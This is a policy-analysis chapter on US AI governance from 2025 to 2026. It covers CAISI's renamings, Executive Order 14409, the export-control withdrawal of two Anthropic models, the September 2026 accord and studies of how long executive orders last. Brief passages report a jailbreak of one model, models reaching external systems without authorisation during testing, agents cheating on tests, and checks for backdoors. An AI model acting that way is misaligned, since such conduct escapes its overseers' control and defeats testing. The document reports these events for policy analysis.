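The US institute's position was less secure. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, and the staff expected changes throughout the spring. At the end of May, Axios reported that the administration planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. The final name dropped the word "safety". On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)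 and would stay within NIST.

Lutnick explained the change in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint doesn't fit the institute very well, since the institute had never had the power to regulate. It tested models by agreement and published voluntary guidance.

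Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks, which were narrower and more specific than the old institute's aims. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) summed up those earlier aims as understanding and defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on how to reduce them. The institute's May 2024 strategy listed three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support coordination on safety among institutions at home and abroad.

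| Area | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central purpose | Understand AI's risks and advise on reducing them | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Tests of companies' models | Voluntary agreements, with tests before and after release | The same, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
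| Guidance | Safety practices for developers | Practices for measuring and improving security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Rival countries' AI | Not a separate goal | Assess how capable it is, who is adopting it, and whether it contains backdoors or other hidden behaviour |
| Other federal agencies | Joint work on national security testing | The same |
| Work abroad | Build a shared approach to safety with other countries' institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of US technology and secure US dominance of AI standards |

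The US institute's testing work continued almost unchanged. Its international work changed the most. The institute had tried to agree on safety methods with other governments, but it was now instructed to defend American companies against those governments' rules.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" may also matter, because cyberattacks and weapons are easier to demonstrate than a future model's escape from human control, a danger that Biden's order had named. Lutnick's list mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. Kyle, by contrast, told Parliament that the British institute would look at risks from the models themselves. The American centre has still looked at how models behave, and its research blog has covered cheating in tests of AI agents, but this work has less support in its written mission than it would have in Britain.

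The US convened the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine other members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. In December 2025 the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name describes the technical work members could still agree on, and probably made it easier for the US to stay.

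### Testing agreements and staff after the renaming

The institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Both remained in place after the change of president, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST confirmed this without saying which terms had changed.

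On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of major developers signed up to five, compared with two under Biden. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

CAISI had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reported that the administration hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

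The centre also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why its AI safety reports had suddenly stopped. The latest assessment listed on the centre's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, the White House announced that day. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name, which also appears on that page. Its six tasks stayed almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

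The more important change that autumn was in who supervised the staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

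Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury the centre's findings if they embarrass the technology industry. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It does have a part in the framework for government access to models before release that Trump set up in June 2026. The president's attention could help the centre get access to more models, but outsiders will have less reason to trust its results if it doesn't publish them.

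### A change of label or a change of purpose?

When Lutnick announced the first American renaming, several observers thought little had changed. FedScoop wrote that the centre's primary role was "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the centre's core mission and credited bipartisan support. The best evidence for this view is that the government later signed testing agreements with three more companies, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to end safety testing.

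Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a deeper shift from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The new instructions on foreign regulation and the emphasis on serving industry support this reading. Carvao was writing in July 2025, a month after the announcement. The centre's public reports stopped about a year later, which makes the point about public accountability look stronger now.

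Testing continued in the US, but it lost much of its value to the public. Companies and officials may still learn a lot from the centre's evaluations. However, researchers, foreign governments and ordinary users can't check unpublished results, and companies have less reason to fix the problems testers report when there are no published findings to put pressure on them.

The "mainly a label" reading is closer to the truth for Britain. The government dropped a stated commitment to study bias, but the institute's budget grew and it kept publishing, including some research on social harms. Its large study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*, goes well beyond the weapons, hacking and crime that Kyle listed in 2025.

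The American centre's written mission was a poor guide to what happened to it. Its six tasks barely changed between June 2025 and the autumn of 2026, but over that period it lost two directors and stopped issuing public reports. Anyone whose plans rely on government testing would do better to watch the centre's budget, its leadership and whether it publishes, because officials can neglect all three without changing its mandate.

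## How US executive policy on AI changed again in 2026

Presidents can reverse their own policies as easily as a predecessor's. Trump changed course on AI more than once in little over a year, and none of the changes needed a vote in Congress. In July 2025 he promised developers less interference. In June 2026 his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, ten days after he had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI. By late September he was praising the same companies for policing themselves.

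### The AI Action Plan

The administration set out its early approach in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. Trump had asked for it six months earlier in Order 14179. The plan is a list of recommended actions, with even less legal force than an executive order. Its entry in the AGORA policy database, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), classes it as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies.

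The plan's first recommendations were for agencies to find and repeal regulations that held back AI, consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money, and revisit Biden-era consumer protection investigations that might burden AI firms. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), later described this part of the plan as "examining and removing onerous regulations".

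The plan also contained some safety measures. CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks, the government would fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and federal research funding would require screening of synthetic DNA orders. But the testing depended on developers' cooperation. Trump did not restore Biden's requirement to report large training runs, and the plan gave the government no say over when companies released models.

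### The sequence in 2026

The table lists the main steps that followed and the legal power behind each.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Trump cancels the signing of an order on frontier AI | None needed |
| June 2 | Trump signs Order 14409, which offers developers a voluntary review | The president's authority over agencies; companies take part by consent |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone | Export controls |
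| July 1 | Both models return | The same controls, which the department can lift |
| Summer | OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | None; the government made a request |
| August 3 | An official confirms that the review framework is final | Order 14409 |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a safety accord with Trump | None; the accord is a voluntary commitment |
| September 29 | Trump tells agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" | The president's authority over agencies |

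### A cancelled signing and a signed order

The change of direction began with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. It appeared so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The White House then started planning an order on AI and cybersecurity. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the administration in court over its contract dispute with the Pentagon.

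Several AI companies had planned to send executives to the Oval Office on May 21 to watch Trump sign. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters that the US was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

Twelve days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. Trump had added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, and he had cut the government's early access to a model from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Politico called the reduction the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs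 AI order after delay* (2026), though some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

### What Order 14409 provides

The main provisions for frontier models are in section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
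2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses early.

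Under the order, the 30 days come before a model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often described the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

Developers can decline to take part. Trump added in section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He cited no particular statute for the order and didn't need one because, unlike Biden, he wasn't compelling companies to hand over information.

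The order is also narrower than Biden's. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would have met Biden's definition, but Order 14409 covers it only if it is also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security. It also notes that Trump left the definition of a covered model to officials and provided no new money. The Treasury, for instance, leads a new clearing house for software flaws but had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget.

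Some of the tasks still resemble those in the order that Trump revoked. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

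The Commerce Department's power to control exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can require a licence before certain American technology goes abroad, and its rules also treat giving it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Congress exempted these decisions from the public notice and comment that most regulations need, and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court, so the department can act within days and a company has few ways to resist.

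The ban did not formally stop Americans from using either model. But it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company announced that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to take the models away from everyone.

The apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reportedly found. Officials feared it would give unapproved users access to Fable 5's hacking abilities. Transformer, citing Axios, reports that the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's security agencies had strengthened their defences.

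The government then worked with Anthropic on its security, Fortune (2026) reported, and both models returned on July 1 after 19 days.

OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, though no order or regulation required it to. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that turned down a similar request, so its agreement is weak evidence that companies felt free to refuse.

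### A framework that nobody outside can read

Trump had asked officials to finish the voluntary framework by August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day.

The administration did not publish the document. Fortune quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling this "baffling" and objecting to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

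The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since attackers could learn from them what it is worried about. It seems to have less reason to keep the public from knowing which officials make the decisions, how long they have, or what they can do with a company's model.

Secrecy also makes the framework less durable. When Trump revoked Biden's order, anyone could read the revocation and work out what had ended. If officials loosen the unpublished framework or stop applying it, researchers and members of Congress may not find out for months. A company could find out sooner, but it would have little reason to complain about a lighter review.

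### Does this amount to licensing?

The administration says it doesn't license AI. On the day Trump signed Order 14409, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". It thought such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

Critics disagree, citing the events of June. Transformer wrote that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model, because officials have shown that they will force a model off the market if they think it is too dangerous. It accepted that very dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called this "the worst version" of a licensing regime because the government had acted after release and without agreed thresholds or a formal test. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), also treated the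 result as licensing in practice.

Before the withdrawal, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had welcomed the order's voluntary approach but warned that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, and he named Anthropic. Ten days later the government acted against Anthropic, using a different legal power. The jailbreak may have been reason enough, but without published criteria outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

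Both sides can find support in section 3(c). Trump wrote that "this section" does not authorise licensing. He did not rule out blocking models under other laws, and section 5 left agencies' existing legal powers intact. The use of export controls therefore didn't breach the order, but a company that had read the order as a promise of free release would have been mistaken.

On balance, the critics seem right about the effect on companies, at least for models that are very good at hacking. A developer would be reckless to release such a model without asking officials first. But one forced withdrawal and one request are weak grounds for calling it a regime. A licensing statute would normally give companies known criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. It would also require the government to review every model that met the criteria, whereas officials can now choose to ignore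 a dangerous one.

The power to restrict exports rests on a statute, so Trump's successor will inherit it. But whether it protects anyone from a dangerous model depends on who is in office and how worried they are at the time.

### "Super Intelligence"

Executive Order 14434, issued on September 29, renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order applies to new documents, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The new term covers the same technology as the old one, because Trump used the definition of AI from a 2020 statute. In computer science, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities.

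*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Only Congress can put that definition into a statute, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would not adopt the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

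Even federal agencies have complied unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that officials mostly used the new name but both terms still appeared on departments' websites. The Department of Energy announced 12 projects to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of them had "AI" in their titles. The renaming required little from agencies, and the president cared about it enough to call people who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy. If agencies apply an order like that inconsistently, they are likely to be even slower to carry out one that requires a lot from them and that the president has stopped mentioning.

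### The accord of September 2026

On the day of the renaming, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access.

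Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
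3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to how large banks manage risk, with each layer meant to catch failures in the one before. The need for a check above management was plain that same day, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

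The industry seems to have written much of the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed it at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also planned a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force was to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies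 and others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The accord itself gives no official the power to inspect or fine a company.

The signatories disagreed with Trump's circle about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with Amodei's view, since it says that turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense.

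### Promises to two presidents

Biden had obtained a similar set of promises on July 21, 2023, three months before he signed Order 14110. The two sets compare as follows.

| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; eight more companies that September and Apple in July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
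| What they promised | Test models inside and outside the company before release; share information on risks; protect model weights; invite outsiders to report flaws; help people recognise AI-generated content; publish models' abilities and limits; study social risks; use AI on major social problems | Set up the four layers of control; meet regularly to agree on standards |
| Who checks | No appointed body; outsiders can compare the promises with what companies publish | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee; Trump also planned an oversight committee |
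| What follows a breach | No set penalty | No set penalty |

Consumer law offers one possible sanction in both cases. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include a company that advertises a safeguard and quietly drops it. But a vague promise is hard to prove false, and the commission has to decide to bring a case.

The accord has stronger provisions for checking compliance than the companies' 2023 commitments. In 2023 the companies promised outside testing of their models, but nobody had to confirm that they were keeping their promises as a whole. An auditor with access to internal records could confirm this.

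The 2023 commitments are stronger on openness, because companies agreed to publish reports on every significant new model. None of the accord's four layers involves publishing anything. If an auditor found serious failures, the public might never hear of them unless the company or the White House chose to disclose them.

The promises belonged to the companies, so neither president could have revoked his own set. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations covered much the same issues, and they outlasted both Order 14110 and Biden's presidency. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the "White House voluntary commitments" among the building blocks of a future national safety framework.

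### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half.

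Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is among the most important commitments for advanced AI, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what some companies did. A firm with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail, and would get a low score as a result. The scores could also overstate compliance if a company published a policy and then neglected it. They do show that, for many of the promises, the public had no way of knowing whether companies were keeping them.

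An earlier review in MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), reached a compatible conclusion from the first seven companies' accounts of what they had done. It found that they had made progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarks for AI-generated content, but much less on transparency and accountability to outsiders.

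Competition also made the promises harder to keep. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. It called the first version experimental, but people were already using it without the report meant to tell them about its risks. The government did not penalize Google for the delay.

A voluntary commitment can also lapse because the company changes. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, eight months after Inflection made its commitments at the White House, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models.

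The record suggests that companies keep promises that are easy to keep or that they had already planned to carry out, and are less likely to keep those that are demanding or would delay a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made both sets of promises, so the same is likely to hold for the accord. Internal controls and a board committee should be fairly easy to set up. The accord will be harder to keep when an auditor finds a serious problem in a company's model and a competitor is about to release one first.

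## Why presidents cannot bind their successors, and how long executive orders last

Presidents abandon commitments for two reasons. The president who made a commitment may decide it is no longer worth keeping, as seems to have happened with Trump's hands-off approach to AI in 2026. Or a successor may never have wanted the policy, as happened with Biden's Executive Order 14110. An executive order offers little protection in either case. Yet presidents leave most inherited orders in place, and research on which ones they revoke helps show how predictable the end of Order 14110 was.

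### When a promise stops being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a sensible and well-meaning government can have good reason to break its own promises. One of their examples was building on a flood plain:

1. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences.
2. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and the government saves its money.
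3. If many people build there anyway, defences become worth their cost, and the government pays for them.
4. People can foresee the third step, so they ignore the announcement and build.

The reasoning also holds in general. Let S be the welfare of society, p the policy the government will follow later, and x what people do beforehand, which depends on the policy they expect. When the government plans ahead, a small change in p affects welfare by ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp). The second term is the effect through people's expectations. By the time the government acts, people have already chosen x, so only the first term matters. The policy that was best in advance is therefore usually no longer best.

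Economists call this time inconsistency. The Nobel Prize committee (2004), which honoured the two economists, gave tax rates and monetary policy as examples of choices it affects. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result was surprising because the problem arises even when every household has the same tastes, without a greedy ruler or a conflict between groups.

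Governments can have trouble making believable promises when they ask AI developers for information. If officials promise not to use safety reports against the companies that write them, the reports should be franker. But if a report reveals a serious danger, officials have a strong reason to act on it despite the promise, and the companies know this in advance. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models soon after Trump had disclaimed any licensing of AI. His aims may not have changed much, but officials had learned of a way around one model's safeguards.

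The usual remedy is to give the later decision to someone other than whoever made the promise, for example by letting an independent central bank set interest rates. A president can't do this with an executive order, because any sitting president can revoke it.

### A successor with different aims

An executive order relies on powers that belong to the presidency, so the next president can use the same powers to revoke it. Even if Biden had added a clause to Executive Order 14110 forbidding its revocation, Trump could have revoked that clause along with the rest of the order.

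In a 1989 essay on how politicians design agencies, the political scientist Terry Moe wrote that people in power know they will eventually lose office and that their opponents may then run whatever they have built. They therefore make a new agency hard to redirect, for instance by writing its duties into law in great detail or giving its leaders fixed terms. These protections also make the agency slow and awkward for its founders, which Moe thought helped to explain why so many agencies seem badly designed.

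The US AI Safety Institute had no such protection, which made it quick to set up and just as easy to redirect.

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, developed a general theory of policy stability. Policies tend to be harder to change when there are more veto players, his term for the people and bodies that control the veto points, and when those players want different things.

For example, suppose that AI policy is on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict rules), and that Biden prefers 7 and Trump prefers 2. If the president decides alone, policy moves from 7 to 2 when Trump takes office. If the Senate must also agree and it prefers 6, the lowest it will accept is 5, which is as close to 6 as 7 is, so Trump gets less than half of the change he wanted.

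The same veto would have limited Biden. If policy had started at 0 and he had needed the consent of a House that preferred 2, he could not have moved policy past 4. Biden avoided that compromise by acting alone, which meant Trump didn't have to compromise either.

### How often presidents revoke orders

New presidents revoke only a fraction of the inherited orders that they would have written differently, so factors other than their own preferences must affect the decision.

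In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied presidents' revocation of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. For each year that an order was in force, her model estimated the risk that a president would revoke it, given that it had lasted that long. The model multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each feature of the order or the political situation. It can also use orders that were still in force in 2013, without assuming when they will end.

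Thrower found that executive orders last longer if they concern foreign policy, if they rest on a recently passed statute, or if the president signed them while at odds with Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes the longer life of orders signed during such conflict to their higher quality and broader consensus. She also mentions preliminary evidence from the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that orders last longer when agencies have spent longer deliberating over them. Orders are less likely to last when the sitting president is ideologically far from the one who signed them.

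Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended them to 2021. Presidents had revoked about a quarter of the nearly 6,500 orders in the resulting dataset. The errors included 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. The corrected results were broadly similar to Thrower's, but Lowande and Poznansky found that most of the estimates could shrink, vanish or change direction depending on which other variables they included in the model. Disagreement between the two presidents held up best, so it is probably the most reliable predictor.

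Lowande and Poznansky also tested their own idea that presidents have less to gain from revoking an order whose results they can't reverse. For example, Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but miles of barrier are still standing. They looked for orders that directly release, move, alter or assign government property or staff, such as orders that sell land or declassify documents. Excluding ceremonial orders, presidents had revoked 21% of these and 30% of the others.

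On average, an order had an 11% chance of revocation during the next full presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party held both the presidency and Congress when the order was issued. It was 6.6 points lower for orders whose results are hard to reverse. Such orders made up most of the total until the early 1950s but only about one in five since the Reagan administration, so more of what modern presidents order is easy for a successor to undo.

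*Between Two Fires*, an unsigned manuscript, examines how the sitting president's circumstances affect whether orders are revoked or amended. It covers 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013, again leaving out ceremonial ones. Presidents revoked 33% of them and substantially amended 11%. The odds of revocation in a given year were 86% lower when the other party controlled Congress, and 56% lower in presidential election years. They also fell as public disapproval of the president rose. The manuscript attributes this to presidents avoiding large changes when Congress or voters are likely to punish them. Amendments, which usually change less, didn't follow the same pattern.

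The most recent presidents have revoked a larger share of their predecessors' orders.

| Orders | Revoked | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|
| All orders from 1937 to January 2021 (Lowande and Poznansky) | About 25% | 2021 |
| Non-ceremonial orders, 1955 to 2013 (*Between Two Fires*) | 33% | 2013 |
| Trump's first term | 72 of 220 (33%) | January 2025 |
| Biden's term | 67 of 162 (41%) | January 22, 2025 |
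| Biden's term, with later revocations | At least 76 of 162 (47%) | Late 2026 |

The two presidents' figures are not directly comparable because the count for Trump's orders covers all four years of Biden's presidency, while the first count for Biden's orders covers only two days of Trump's second term. The count for Trump's orders also includes five that he had revoked himself. Trump has since revoked more of Biden's orders, including a 2024 order on women's health research. Blank Rome's *President Donald Trump Executive Order Tracker* lists the order that replaced it.

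Comparing the start of each presidency is fairer. According to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*, Biden revoked 42 of Trump's orders (19%) in his first 100 days, a record at the time. Trump revoked more than twice that share of Biden's orders on the first day of his second term.

### What an average hides

An average of 25% or 41% is a poor guide to any single order, because presidents use orders for different purposes. Many orders adjust federal pay, close offices for a holiday or settle who runs a department if its head dies. Few presidents have a political reason to reverse these routine orders, so the average overstates their risk of reversal. Including them also lowers the average, so it understates the risk for a prominent order that the other party dislikes.

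By March 2025 Trump had revoked nine of Biden's first ten executive orders, which dealt with subjects such as racial equity, climate change, immigration and the pandemic. But on his first day he revoked only one of the roughly 17 orders in which Biden had imposed or extended sanctions on foreigners, the one concerning the West Bank.

On a few subjects, revocation is almost automatic when the presidency changes party. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made federal contractors tell workers they didn't have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009, each within weeks of taking office. Since the 1980s, presidents have done the same with a ban on aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions.

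The number of revocations can also exaggerate how much policy changed. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, clearing out ones that the White House called "obsolete or inactive". These make up nearly a quarter of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. Reagan's list was over five times as long as Trump's from January 2025, although Lawfare describes Trump's as the most extensive in any single order. Most revocations come from a president of the same party as the one who signed the order, and 29% come from the president who signed it. Many of these are probably updates.

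A low revocation rate can make orders look more durable than they are, because an order can stay formally in force after officials have stopped carrying it out. All of these studies measure how long orders remain formally in force, which is only part of durability.

### Orders that lasted for decades

Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of September 1993 is probably the best-known order to have lasted. It requires agencies to send their most important draft regulations to the White House budget office for review, usually with an estimate of costs and benefits. George W. Bush amended it twice, and Obama cancelled both amendments. In 2023 Biden raised the cost threshold for especially significant rules from $100 million a year to $200 million. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Executive Orders* (2024) urged Trump to revoke Biden's changes and reinstate the original. Trump revoked them on January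 20, 2025, in the same list of revocations that included Order 14110. A month later he extended the reviews to independent regulators.

A Republican president restored Order 12866, a Democrat's order, on the day he revoked 67 others. The main reason is surely that it gives presidents more control over their own agencies, which is useful to both parties. It also has organised supporters, including business groups that want regulators to count costs. And it gets little public attention, so a president would gain few votes by attacking it.

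Organised support can protect a much more visible order for a long time. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson signed Order 11246, which banned discrimination by federal contractors and required them to take steps to ensure equal opportunity. Some of Reagan's officials wanted to weaken it in the mid-1980s, but civil rights groups opposed them, as did large employers, who had built their hiring practices around the order. It lasted almost 60 years, until Trump revoked it in January 2025, when the parties were much further apart on the subject.

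The political scientist Eric Patashnik argued in a 2008 book that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it, by weakening the interests that opposed it and giving others a reason to invest in the new arrangement. That explanation fits both cases. Airline deregulation lasted because airlines rebuilt their routes and businesses around it. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, but the groups that wanted them back remained strong, and Congress gradually reopened some and created others. Patashnik was writing about statutes, but his argument should matter even more for executive orders, because a president can revoke them without Congress and their survival depends on someone making revocation politically damaging.

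### Was the end of Order 14110 foreseeable?

Most of the predictors pointed towards revocation if a Republican won the 2024 election.

| Feature | What makes an order last | Order 14110 | Effect on its chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two presidents | Similar views | Biden and Trump were far apart | Bad |
| Congress at signing | Conflict with the president | Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate | Slightly good |
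| Congress under the successor | Control by the other party | Republicans held both chambers | Bad |
| The successor's popularity | High disapproval | Gallup put disapproval of Trump at 48% in January 2025 | Good |
| Legal basis | A recent statute | The duties on companies rested on statutes from 1950 and 1977 | Bad |
| Subject | Foreign policy | Mostly domestic | Bad |
| Prominence and complexity | A short order that few people notice | Very long, and widely covered in the press | Bad |
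| Results | Hard to reverse | Mostly instructions, studies and guidance | Bad |

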